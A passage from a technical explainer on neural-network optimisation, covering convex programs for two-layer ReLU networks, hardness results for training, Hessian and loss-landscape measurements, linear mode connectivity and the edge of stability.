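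The convex program and the original problem have the same lowest value if the network has at least as many hidden units as the program's solution has nonzero vectors. Pilanci and Ergen proved this with duality theory. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) later gave a simpler proof that doesn't use duality.

The three-point dataset has six patterns. A unit can be on for all the examples, none, the left one, the left two, the right one or the right two. It can't be on for the middle example alone, or for the outer two without the middle one. With one weight and one bias per vector, the program has 24 variables and 36 inequalities. For ρ = 0.01, the solution is

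0.94 relu(x) + 0.94 relu(−x) + 0.03

where the constant comes from a third unit that is always on. The MSE is 0.0009 and the penalised loss is 0.039, compared with 0.235 at the bad minimum. A convex solver reaches this solution from any starting point.

### Counting the patterns

The number of patterns determines the cost. If X has rank r, meaning r linearly independent columns, the number of patterns P satisfies

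P ≤ 2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed from k = 0 to r − 1

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Data with no special alignments reach this bound.

| Examples | Rank of X | Patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (one input and a bias) | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 3 (two inputs and a bias) | 9,902 |
| 100 | 10 | about 3.8 trillion |
| 100 | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |

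For n training examples with d inputs each and a data matrix of rank r, Pilanci and Ergen bound the solution time by a constant times d³r³(n/r)³ʳ. This bound is polynomial in n when the rank is fixed, but exponential in the rank, so it grows quickly with n even at a modest rank. They apply the convex program to a simple convolutional network in which each hidden unit receives only a small patch of an image. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the rank is 9, so doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound by 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

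### Sampling patterns

Practical solvers use only some of the patterns. They draw random vectors u, record which examples each one switches on, and solve the program for those patterns alone. The smaller problem is still convex, and its solution gives a valid ReLU network, but a better one may exist. Mishkin and colleagues prove that the smaller problem reaches the same optimum as the full one if the sample contains every pattern that an optimal network uses, but checking this in advance would require knowing such a network.

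*CRONOS* (Feng, Frangella and Pilanci, 2024) cites a more general bound by Kim and Pilanci. For n training examples and a number of random patterns proportional to log n, the lowest penalised loss is, with high probability, at most C√log(2n) times the true minimum, where C is an unspecified constant. For 50,000 examples, the square root alone is about 3.4. The bound therefore doesn't show that the increase in loss from sampling is negligible, although later work has described it that way.

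Mishkin and colleagues also study a version without the inequalities. In this "gated" model, v_i can take any value, and a fixed gate determines which examples it applies to. Without a ridge penalty and with suitable patterns, the gated model reaches the same lowest loss as the ReLU program. With a penalty, it is an approximation. Its features are the columns of the matrices D_iX. A lazily trained ReLU network uses the same features when only its hidden weights change, but the gated model also has a group penalty, which lets it keep a few patterns and discard the rest.

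### The largest problems solved

Mishkin and colleagues compared convex solvers with ordinary training on 438 small problems, using 73 datasets with six penalty strengths each. Their solver for the gated model solved half of the problems about 100 times faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. In a separate test with targets from a known network of 100 units, four of ten SGD runs got stuck, while every convex run classified all the training data correctly. The convex solver's patterns in that test included all those that SGD had visited, which helped it somewhat.

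*CRONOS* applies the convex program to larger images and to language. For deep networks, it alternates between solving the program for the last two layers and training the earlier layers with a variant of Adam. The table compares CRONOS's results with those of the best ordinary optimiser in each test.

| Task | Part with a convex problem | Convex method | Best ordinary optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
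| MNIST digits, gated model | Whole two-layer network | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images, gated model | Whole two-layer network | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, two classes only | Last two of four layers | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Film reviews, frozen GPT-2 features | Two-layer network on top | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned GPT-2 features | Two-layer network on top | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The gain on frozen GPT-2 features doesn't isolate the effect of convexity, because the ordinary optimiser trained only one linear layer on top of them. On CIFAR-10, the convex method beats ordinary training of the same gated model, but finding the best two-layer network doesn't make up for the advantages of a deeper architecture. The normally trained ResNet-18 in Chizat and colleagues' experiments reached 91.0%.

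Convex programs also exist for deeper networks. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) gives one for three-layer networks and applies it to all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and all 60,000 of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. These runs sampled only 40 combinations of patterns, replaced the inequalities with a penalty, and used SGD or Adam instead of an exact solver, so their solutions aren't guaranteed to be global minima of the original problem.

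### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, use the convex program to learn which of two responses people prefer. They freeze a language model and train a two-layer ReLU network on its features, first with the convex program and then by adjusting only the last layer, which is also a convex problem. Their method needed as little as 17.6% of the computation of direct preference optimisation, a common method that updates the language model itself. However, the two methods do different jobs, because Feng and Pilanci's only trains a separate network to score responses.

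Restricting the patterns also reduces the computation. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which leaves far fewer patterns. Suppose there are 100 training examples with ten inputs each, and each hidden unit has no bias and uses only two of the inputs. There are 45 pairs of inputs with at most 200 patterns each, so at most 9,000 patterns replace 3.8 trillion. However, the solution may be poor if the best network isn't sparse.

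Some newer convex reformulations are exact but still hard to solve. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) covers activation functions made of polynomial pieces, whereas Pilanci and Ergen's construction depends on the scaling property of ReLU. The variables in its convex problem form a matrix that must be completely positive, meaning a sum of matrices zzᵀ where the vector z has no negative entries. Such matrices form a convex set, but testing whether a matrix belongs to it is NP-hard.

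*Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) uses a similar set for deep linear networks. It concludes that the result is mainly of structural value, because reduced-rank regression, a standard method, already finds the best linear network directly.

A convex form can also be useful for analysis. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) uses one to study how the global minima of a ReLU network with one input connect to each other. The convex problem has a single solution, and these minima are the different ways of writing that solution as a network.

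### Worst-case hardness

No known algorithm trains every network to its global minimum in time polynomial in the size of the input, and there is strong evidence that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm.

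Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, prove that minimising squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. They translate the set cover problem into a training set. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether k of the given sets are enough to include every element of a list. The ReLU has one weight per set, plus two extra weights that some of the examples keep close to fixed values, one near 1 and the other near a small number ε.

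For each element, one example has a target of 0, and the unit can output 0 only if some set containing that element has a sufficiently negative weight. For each set, another example has a target of ε, and making the set's weight negative leaves a squared error of ε² on that example. The total squared error can therefore be as low as kε² exactly when k sets are enough to cover every element. Manurangsi and Reichman also prove that getting within a large factor of the lowest error is NP-hard.

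If one ReLU unit can fit the data exactly, finding the fit is easy. Each positive target gives a linear equation and each zero target gives a linear inequality, and standard software solves such systems quickly. With two units, even deciding whether an exact fit exists is NP-hard.

These proofs use many inputs, but *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) shows that training is NP-hard even with two inputs, if the number of hidden units can grow. The training sets in its proof force the network to form "levees", stripes in the plane where the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each levee takes four hidden units and can run in only a few directions. Its direction encodes a choice, and further examples ensure that the network can fit all the data only if a given logic puzzle has a solution. The question is again whether the error can be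 zero, so guaranteeing an error within any fixed factor of the minimum is also NP-hard.

Exact training is probably even harder with two outputs. The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. For example, x² = 2 has a real solution, but x² = −1 does not. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in this class and is as hard as any problem in it. The class contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger.

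Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with specially chosen connections. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, extended the result to fully connected two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. With a single output, one can search through the hidden units' possible activation patterns and output-weight signs, solving a convex problem for each combination. With two outputs, rescaling a unit can turn only one of its outgoing weights into 1 or −1. The other still multiplies the incoming weights, so the equations contain products of unknowns. Some training sets of whole numbers can then be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

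### How training can be both convex and NP-hard

The convex program is consistent with these results, because a convex problem can still be too large to solve. In Manurangsi and Reichman's construction, the number of inputs grows with the size of the set cover problem, so the number of patterns can grow exponentially.

With two inputs, the program has only about n² patterns, so a solver can handle it in polynomial time. But it solves a different problem from the one Froese and Hertrich prove hard. As they point out, the program includes a penalty and may need a very wide network, possibly with as many hidden units as examples. A network that wide can always fit the data exactly if no input appears with two different targets, so the hard problem is to fit the data with fewer units.

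Limiting the number of units would make the program non-convex. The networks relu(x) and relu(−x) each use one unit, but their average uses two, so the solutions with at most one nonzero vector don't form a convex set. The group penalty favours solutions with few units but can't enforce a limit.

Hardness results show that no fast algorithm can handle every dataset, unless every problem in NP has one, but typical data may be easier. The proofs arrange the training examples so that fitting them requires solving a hard problem, and there is no reason to expect images or measurements to be arranged that way. Training in practice also doesn't need an exact global minimum. Manurangsi and Reichman show that if all inputs and weights have length at most 1, an algorithm can train a network with a fixed number of hidden units to within a fixed small distance of the lowest error in polynomial time,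 although their algorithm is too slow to be practical. Abrahamsen and colleagues call ∃ℝ-completeness an "indication" of practical difficulty, not an ultimate truth.

The hardness results limit what anyone can prove about gradient descent. A theorem showing that gradient descent quickly reaches a global minimum must assume something about the data, the width or the starting weights, as the theorems for very wide networks do. Without such an assumption, the theorem would imply a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

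### Networks that are convex in their inputs

*Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) introduced networks that are convex in a different sense, in that the output is a convex function of the input x when the weights are fixed. A ReLU network has this property if all the weights after the first hidden layer are nonnegative, because each later layer then adds up convex functions with nonnegative coefficients and applies ReLU, which is convex and never decreases.

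This helps when a trained network is part of another optimisation problem, such as finding the input with the lowest predicted cost. *Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling* (2026) uses it for planning in power systems. Each hidden value z = relu(s) becomes a variable with the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s. Minimising the output pushes z down to the larger of 0 and s, which is relu(s). Finding the best input is then a linear program if any other constraints and costs are also linear.

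Training such a network is still non-convex, because the earlier proof based on rescaling a ReLU unit also works when the weights must be nonnegative. The restriction can still make exact fitting easier in theory. Froese and Hertrich give an algorithm that finds an exact fit with k hidden units and d inputs when the fitted function must be convex. Its running time is exponential in k²d but polynomial in the size of the dataset.

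### When a convex method is worth using

The convex program is best suited to small or medium-sized tables of data for which a two-layer network is a reasonable model. Mishkin and colleagues compared their two convex models with random forests and support vector machines, both standard methods for such data, on 18 classification datasets. One of the convex models was best or tied for best on 14. The gated model is easier to try first because it has no inequalities and is much faster to solve. Repeated runs with the same patterns and penalty reach the same lowest loss, so users don't need to tune a learning rate or compare random starts. They still have to choose the penalty strength and the number of patterns.

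Convex training also suits features from a large frozen network. Least squares is simpler if a linear last layer is accurate enough. Otherwise, a convex two-layer network on top adds flexibility without adding bad minima. But when the features need to change, most of the training problem remains non-convex, and making the last two layers convex guarantees nothing about the rest.

The program can also be used to check an ordinary training run on a small network. The check compares the network's penalised loss with that of the convex solution, found using sampled patterns and the same data and penalty. If the convex solution has a clearly lower loss and needs no more hidden units than the network has, the run did not reach a global minimum. If the trained network has the lower loss, the sample missed some useful patterns, and adding the network's own patterns makes the comparison fairer. A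 sampled program can't prove that a run reached a global minimum, because only the full set of patterns gives a lower bound that applies to every network.

A lower training loss may not improve predictions. Mishkin and colleagues found that, on 20 datasets, networks trained by solving convex programs were about as accurate on new data as those trained with SGD and Adam. A convex reformulation therefore offers little practical benefit for a deep network that already trains reliably.

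## Measuring the shape of the loss during training

A deep network's loss isn't convex. To find out how non-convex it is in the regions training passes through, researchers measure the loss, or its curvature, near the weights of real training runs. Networks have so many weights that each method samples only a few lines, planes or directions. Like the earlier tests, these measurements can therefore prove that the loss isn't convex, but they can't prove that it is.

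### Along a straight line

*Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) measured the loss along a straight line from initial to trained weights for seven models, including fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The loss generally fell smoothly and looked almost convex, apart from a flat stretch near the start. One exception was a convolutional network, which had a wide, low barrier near its initial weights, possibly because those weights were too large. The other was a generative model, which had a bad local minimum on the line, but training did not pass near it.

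A loss can fall all the way along a line without being convex there. A linear network with two weights, a and b, can have the toy loss (1 − ab)². On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), both weights equal the same value c, so the loss is (1 − c²)². It falls throughout but is concave until c reaches about 0.58. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this tiny linear network reproduces the main shapes they saw in large ones, including the flat start.

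The loss along the line can also fail to show an obstacle that slowed training. The earlier run from (0.5, −0.49) spent a long time near the saddle at the origin before ending near (1.002, 0.998). On the straight line between the run's start and end, ab rises steadily from −0.245 to 1, so the loss falls from 1.55 to 0 without a plateau.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, repeated the line test on networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting data. For a simple one-dimensional equation, they compared two losses, the squared error in the equation and an energy that is lowest at the solution. Like MSE, both are convex in the function the network computes but not in its weights. The loss fell along the whole line in all 60 trials, even when the initial weights were two or five times their usual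 size. They also cite work showing that changing the optimiser and learning rate can break this pattern.

Starting the line later in training can give a very different result. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), cites experiments by Frankle and by Vlaar and Frankle in which the loss rose sharply along the line from an early point in a run to its end. Convexity rules out such a rise, so two points on the same run need not share a convex region, even though training got from one to the other.

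The loss can also be measured along the direction of the next weight update. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* for language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. Close to the current weights, the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) was almost a straight line. The curvature of the overall loss in this direction peaked early in training and then fell. The largest curvature across all directions may behave differently.

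### In a random plane

Pictures of loss surfaces often show the loss on a plane through the trained parameters, spanned by two random directions. A bowl in such a picture is weak evidence of convexity. The curvature in a random direction is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and Podorozhny (2026) shows in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* that every eigenvalue has the same expected weight. A few large positive eigenvalues can therefore outweigh many small negative ones and make the surface look convex.

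Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, with ten curvatures of +100 and 990 of −0.5. The average curvature in a random direction is

(10 × 100 − 990 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.5

Although 99% of the curvatures are negative, the loss curves upward along about 89% of random directions. On about 63% of random planes, the loss looks like a bowl at the centre.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard plotted nine random planes for each of their two losses. Some planes around the initial weights contained saddles, but all of those around the solution looked convex. In the same networks, however, most eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were large and positive, so random planes would probably have looked convex even if some of the small eigenvalues were negative. The planes also extended only 1 unit from a solution whose weight vector had a length of about 8.

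The way the loss is computed can make its surface look rough. When Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard drew 100 new random sample points for every evaluation, the energy loss turned into pure noise, while the squared-error loss kept its bowl shape. The energy varied far more from one sample point to another than the squared error did. Using the same examples at every point of a plot avoids this problem.

The apparent width of a valley in the loss depends on the scale of the weights, because rescaling a linear or ReLU unit changes the curvatures of the loss but not the function the network computes. Comparing the widths of two networks' valleys is therefore misleading unless their weights have similar scales.

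Following chosen directions can reveal flat paths that random planes miss. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard took 500 steps from a solution, each in the direction with curvature closest to zero. They ended up a distance of about 20 from the solution, while the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹. This was possible partly because the 20 units in the last hidden layer computed only 11 or 13 linearly independent functions, depending on the loss function. Some changes to the output weights therefore cancel out, as they do when a linear model has a duplicated input.

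### Estimating the Hessian's eigenvalues

Estimating the Hessian's eigenvalues requires only its products with chosen vectors, not the matrix itself. Two gradients are enough to approximate one product:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε)

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use this formula for models whose weights are spread over many processors.

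The Lanczos method turns such products into eigenvalue estimates. It starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by H, removes the components along all earlier vectors, and rescales the result to length 1. It then repeats this with the new vector. After m rounds, the numbers q_iᵀHq_j, where the q's are the vectors produced so far, form a small m × m matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of H, and the estimates of the largest and smallest become accurate first. Each estimate also has a weight, which approximates the share of H's eigenvalues near it.

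In the example with 1,000 weights, two rounds recover both +100 and −0.5 exactly, with weights that average 1% and 99%. Real spectra need far more rounds. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 rounds for a language model with 150 million parameters. Storing the vectors took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs.

The estimates can go wrong if ε is too small, because rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients, or too large, because the formula then averages the curvature over a wide region. For a language model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev found clearly separated large eigenvalues only when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

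Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found very large negative eigenvalues. They used only ten rounds and text sequences of 64 tokens, and they didn't know what data the model had been trained on. They call the result "only indicative".

Counting negative eigenvalues requires a threshold, because many lie so close to zero that estimation error can determine their sign. Podorozhny counts a negative eigenvalue only if its magnitude is more than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. Because this threshold is relative, multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the count, as it can with a fixed threshold.

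Some studies reduce the computation by examining only a few directions. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) uses 24 directions to study fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's existing weights. With one selection of training data, the curvature matrix for these directions had no negative eigenvalues from the middle of training onward. With two other selections, averages of 3.0 and 4.3 negative eigenvalues remained at the end. The smallest eigenvalue within a subspace is never below the smallest overall, so the negative eigenvalues show that the loss isn't convex, but finding none in 24 directions is little evidence about the other directions.

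### Negative curvature from start to finish

Negative curvature tends to fade during training when a network ends up fitting its target almost perfectly. In Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard's networks, the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue started between roughly -10 and -100 and rose to about zero, while the largest eigenvalue also rose. This is consistent with the earlier formula, in which the only term that can be negative is proportional to the residuals.

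The change can also coincide with the end of a plateau. In one setting of *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue was about −0.005 during the plateau and its largest about 2.8. After convergence, the smallest was about +0.0001, which the paper interprets as the first genuine local minimum of the run. The estimation method, repeated multiplication by the Hessian, approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so the true value may be lower than the estimate. The estimates therefore show negative curvature during the plateau but don't rule it out after convergence.

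Language models never fit their training text exactly, and their loss continues to have negative curvature. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found negative curvature throughout pretraining in models with up to 787 million parameters. After the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, the most negative curvature was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature.

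Even a ratio of one tenth matters if the loss is treated as quadratic. Along a direction with negative curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the critical point by 1 + η|λ|, so the distance grows at every learning rate η. At the stability limit, η = 2/λ_max, a ratio |λ|/λ_max of one tenth gives a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 95 over 25 steps. Actual training remains stable, so the quadratic approximation must fail before the distance grows that much. Cai and colleagues call this mismatch the "edge of convexity".

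The ratio also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so the relevant curvatures are those of a rescaled Hessian. Rescaling can't change how many eigenvalues are negative, but it can greatly change their sizes. For example, suppose two weights that don't interact have curvatures of 100 and −0.5 and typical gradient sizes of 100 and 0.01. After rescaling, the curvatures are 1 and −50.

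Meterez and colleagues found a similar effect in their language model. After rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones when each batch had 64 text sequences, and much larger when it had 1,024. The corresponding directions lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is rarely active hidden units, whose tiny gradients Adam magnifies. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same rescaling.

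In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the special case of a pretrained billion-parameter language model that continues training with its weights rounded to a few bits. Positive and negative eigenvalues made up comparable shares of the spectrum. With 3-bit weights, the share of eigenvalues within 0.001 of zero rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps. They conclude that training slows in flat regions around saddles. However, the largest eigenvalues shrank too, and when a whole spectrum shrinks, more of it falls within a fixed distance of zero. Training with rounded weights also uses a substitute for the true gradient, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training.

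### Averaging runs that share a beginning

The weights of networks that share the beginning of their training can often be averaged without raising the loss. This property is called linear mode connectivity, and it is surprising because averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually raises the loss.

Yunis tested more than two networks at a time. Yunis trained one network for a while, made several copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order, then evaluated random weighted averages of the finished networks, which are points in their convex hull. The tests covered image classifiers and a regression network.

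If the copies separated late enough, almost every average had a lower training loss than the nearest finished network, whereas random changes to a finished network nearly always made it worse. "Late enough" could still be early in training, often before the loss had halved. The distances between the finished networks were similar to the distances they had travelled since separating, so they weren't just close neighbours. They also spanned many dimensions. One experiment with more than 300 finished networks showed no sign that their hull was confined to a few directions.

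Yunis also looked for a moment when training enters a convex region, but found none. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue was almost always negative and small in magnitude compared with the largest, and the ratio between them didn't change noticeably when averaging began to work. The loss between two possible next steps looked convex nearly all the time, even before averaging worked.

Low loss throughout a hull doesn't imply that the loss is convex there. The earlier W-shaped curve, (x² − 1)², equals 1.56 at x = −1.5 and x = 1.5 and is lower everywhere between them, despite its hump. The hull test compares averages with finished networks, so it could miss such humps. The negative eigenvalues and the barriers between early and late points are also evidence against a single convex basin that contains the rest of the run. The experiment shows only that related runs end in a wide region of low loss,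 where averaging is safe and often helpful.

The networks in a hull differ from one another. When they didn't fit the training data perfectly, the set of examples that all of them classified correctly was much smaller than each network's accuracy would suggest. Yunis attributes successful averaging to the strongest directions of each weight matrix, which settle early in training. Copies of a network that are trained separately after that point have the same directions. Networks without a shared beginning didn't have these directions in common or a low-loss line between them, even when they saw the data in the same order.

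According to Yunis, other researchers found linear connections between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Some researchers use these connections to combine several fine-tuned models into one.

### Curved paths between separate runs

Networks trained from different random starts usually have a barrier on the straight line between them, as Goodfellow and colleagues found. In 2018, Garipov and co-authors and Draxler and co-authors found that a curved path can often avoid it. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard reproduced this with a simple curve between solutions θ₁ and θ₂:

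(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)p + t²θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

They trained the control point p, which has one entry per network weight, to keep the loss along the curve close to its value at the ends. For both of their loss functions, the loss rose to a high barrier along the straight line but stayed flat along the curve.

In the toy loss, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give zero loss, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives a loss of 0.32. With p = (0.75, 0.75), the loss along the curve never exceeds 0.0003 because the curve closely follows the minima where ab = 1. When a low-loss path has to bend, it is a sign that the valley is curved rather than convex.

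No such path joins (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because a has to pass through zero, where the loss is 1. Adding a second hidden unit makes one possible. With output a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, the first unit can shrink to zero while the second grows to produce the whole output. The first can then grow back with both signs reversed while the second shrinks. The output stays at 1, so the loss stays at zero. Yunis cites a general proof that uses spare units in a similar way, which helps explain why connected solutions are common in large networks.

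### How much comes from relabelling units?

Entezari and co-authors proposed in 2021 that putting hidden units in matching order would usually remove the loss barrier between separately trained networks. Yunis reports that Ainsworth and co-authors confirmed this in 2022 for wide networks but not for standard ResNets, and that Benzing and co-authors found the same. Differences in the order of hidden units therefore account for much of the barrier between wide networks, but not for all barriers.

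Two transformers can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them after the best possible reordering. In a basic attention layer, the scores that determine how much one token affects another depend on the query weights Q and key weights K only through the product QKᵀ. Replacing Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix M, and reordering is only one special case. Similarly, only rescaling turns the toy point (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2).

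Yunis found that hulls from different initial runs shared even fewer correct predictions than the networks within one hull. Reordering units never changes a network's predictions, so it can't turn one of these solutions into the other, though it might still lower the barrier between them.

Reordering a network's hidden units moves it to a distant point in weight space where the Hessian has exactly the same eigenvalues. This can remove a loss barrier between two networks, but it leaves every negative curvature in place. Because barriers and local curvature measure different things, no single percentage describes how much of the non-convexity is due to reordering.

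## Setting learning rates with convex and quadratic models

Theory gives the largest learning rate at which gradient descent is stable on a quadratic loss, and it bounds the final loss under any learning rate schedule when the loss is convex. A deep network's loss is neither quadratic nor convex, but both results still predict a surprising amount about real training runs.

### The edge of stability

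Gradient descent with learning rate η diverges on a quadratic if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, exceeds 2/η. On other losses, the same limit determines which minima gradient descent can settle at. At a minimum of (1 − ab)², the sharpness is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.4, the limit is 5, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (2, 0.5), although both have zero loss.

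Suppose a run starts at (2, 0.51), near the unstable minimum, with a loss of 0.0004. At first, as the quadratic model predicts, the residual changes sign and grows by a factor of about 2.4 at every step. After five steps the loss is 1.9. On a quadratic the loss would keep growing, but here the weights move to a different region, and after 14 steps they are close to (1, 1) with a loss below 0.001.

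In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness of real networks tends to rise towards the limit during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of largest curvature, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

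But training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over longer periods, though not at every step, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and called the rise in sharpness that leads to it progressive sharpening. They observed both phenomena with MSE and with cross-entropy.

The learning rate η was limiting the sharpness. Cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, and it stopped only at the new limit, 2/η = 300. With momentum m, the limit is (2 + 2m)/η, and the sharpness rose to that value instead.

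This makes the quadratic limit a poor guide if one measures the sharpness only at the start. For a VGG image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. The limit on the learning rate is 0.32 at the initial sharpness, but staying under the limit for the whole run would require a rate below 0.0009. Small learning rates also slow training. In one cross-entropy experiment, training took 3,700 steps at a rate small enough to avoid the edge and 1,000 steps at a larger rate.

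Sharpening is weaker in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. The effect of width fits the theory of lazy training, in which the Hessian of a very wide network hardly changes.

### Why training doesn't diverge

The toy loss shows exactly how an oscillation can lead to a flatter minimum. Write r for the residual ab − 1. One step of gradient descent turns a into a − 2ηrb and b into b − 2ηra, so

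a² − b² becomes (1 − 4η²r²)(a² − b²)

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but gradient descent with finite steps shrinks it whenever the residual is small but not zero. Among the minima, where ab = 1, sharpness is lower when a² and b² are closer together, so an oscillating run drifts towards flatter minima. With η = 0.4, the oscillation can die out only where the sharpness is below 5, which requires a difference between a² and b² below 1.5.

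*Self-Stabilization* (2022) describes the general mechanism. Let S be the sharpness, and suppose the weights jump back and forth by a distance x along the direction of largest curvature. Averaged over the two ends of the jump, the gradient is approximately

∇L + (x²/2)∇S

The second term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness, more strongly as the oscillation grows. The size of the oscillation is multiplied by about ηS − 1 at each step. When the sharpness is above the limit, the oscillation grows until it pushes the sharpness back below it. The oscillation then shrinks, and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again. A quadratic has constant sharpness, so ∇S is zero and the oscillation keeps growing if the sharpness is above the limit.

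*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models this feedback with three equations, for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The equations reproduce the loss and sharpness of networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer trained with MSE at η = 0.02. They also explain the loss spikes. The oscillation starts out tiny, so the sharpness overshoots the limit while the oscillation grows. If the limit is 100 and the sharpness is 105, for example, the oscillation grows by 10% per step and takes about 48 steps to grow a hundredfold.

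In the model, a larger initial oscillation makes both the overshoot and the spike smaller. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the steepest direction in large training runs, but tests the idea only within the model, on a small network trained with MSE.

This feedback keeps the sharpness near 2/η once it is there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why it gets there at all. Measure the curvature along each step, averaged over the step, and then average over the run with each step weighted by its squared length. The result is exactly

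2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of squared step lengths)

Because the loss can fall only a finite amount, its total decrease divided by the sum of squared step lengths goes to zero if that sum grows without limit. The average curvature then approaches 2/η. In Litman's example, a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with MSE and a learning rate of η = 0.5, the sharpness levels off near the predicted value of 2/η = 4.

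Every minimum of the toy loss has a sharpness of at least 4, so no minimum is stable if η is above 0.5. At η = 0.55, gradient descent can end up alternating between two points with losses of 0.060 and 0.113. The curvature along its steps then averages 2/0.55, or 3.64, consistent with the formula. At η = 0.4, a run that converges to (1, 1) takes ever shorter steps. The sum stays finite, and the sharpness ends at 4, below the limit of 5. The formula therefore applies to runs that keep moving and doesn't show that sharpness must rise in every run.

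Sharpness doesn't always rise during training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. At the lowest rates, sharpness fell and the loss barely improved. At intermediate rates, sharpness ended above its initial value. It was inversely proportional to the learning rate only at high rates.

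Below the edge, the optimiser hardly mattered once they had corrected for its total step size. Momentum of 0.9, in the usual form that sums past gradients, multiplies the long-run step by ten, so it behaves like plain gradient descent with ten times the learning rate. Near the edge, the optimisers differed because each has its own stability limit.

### Small batches and language models

Most training uses small random batches, and the sharpness then settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of the gap:

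ηβσ²/(4α)

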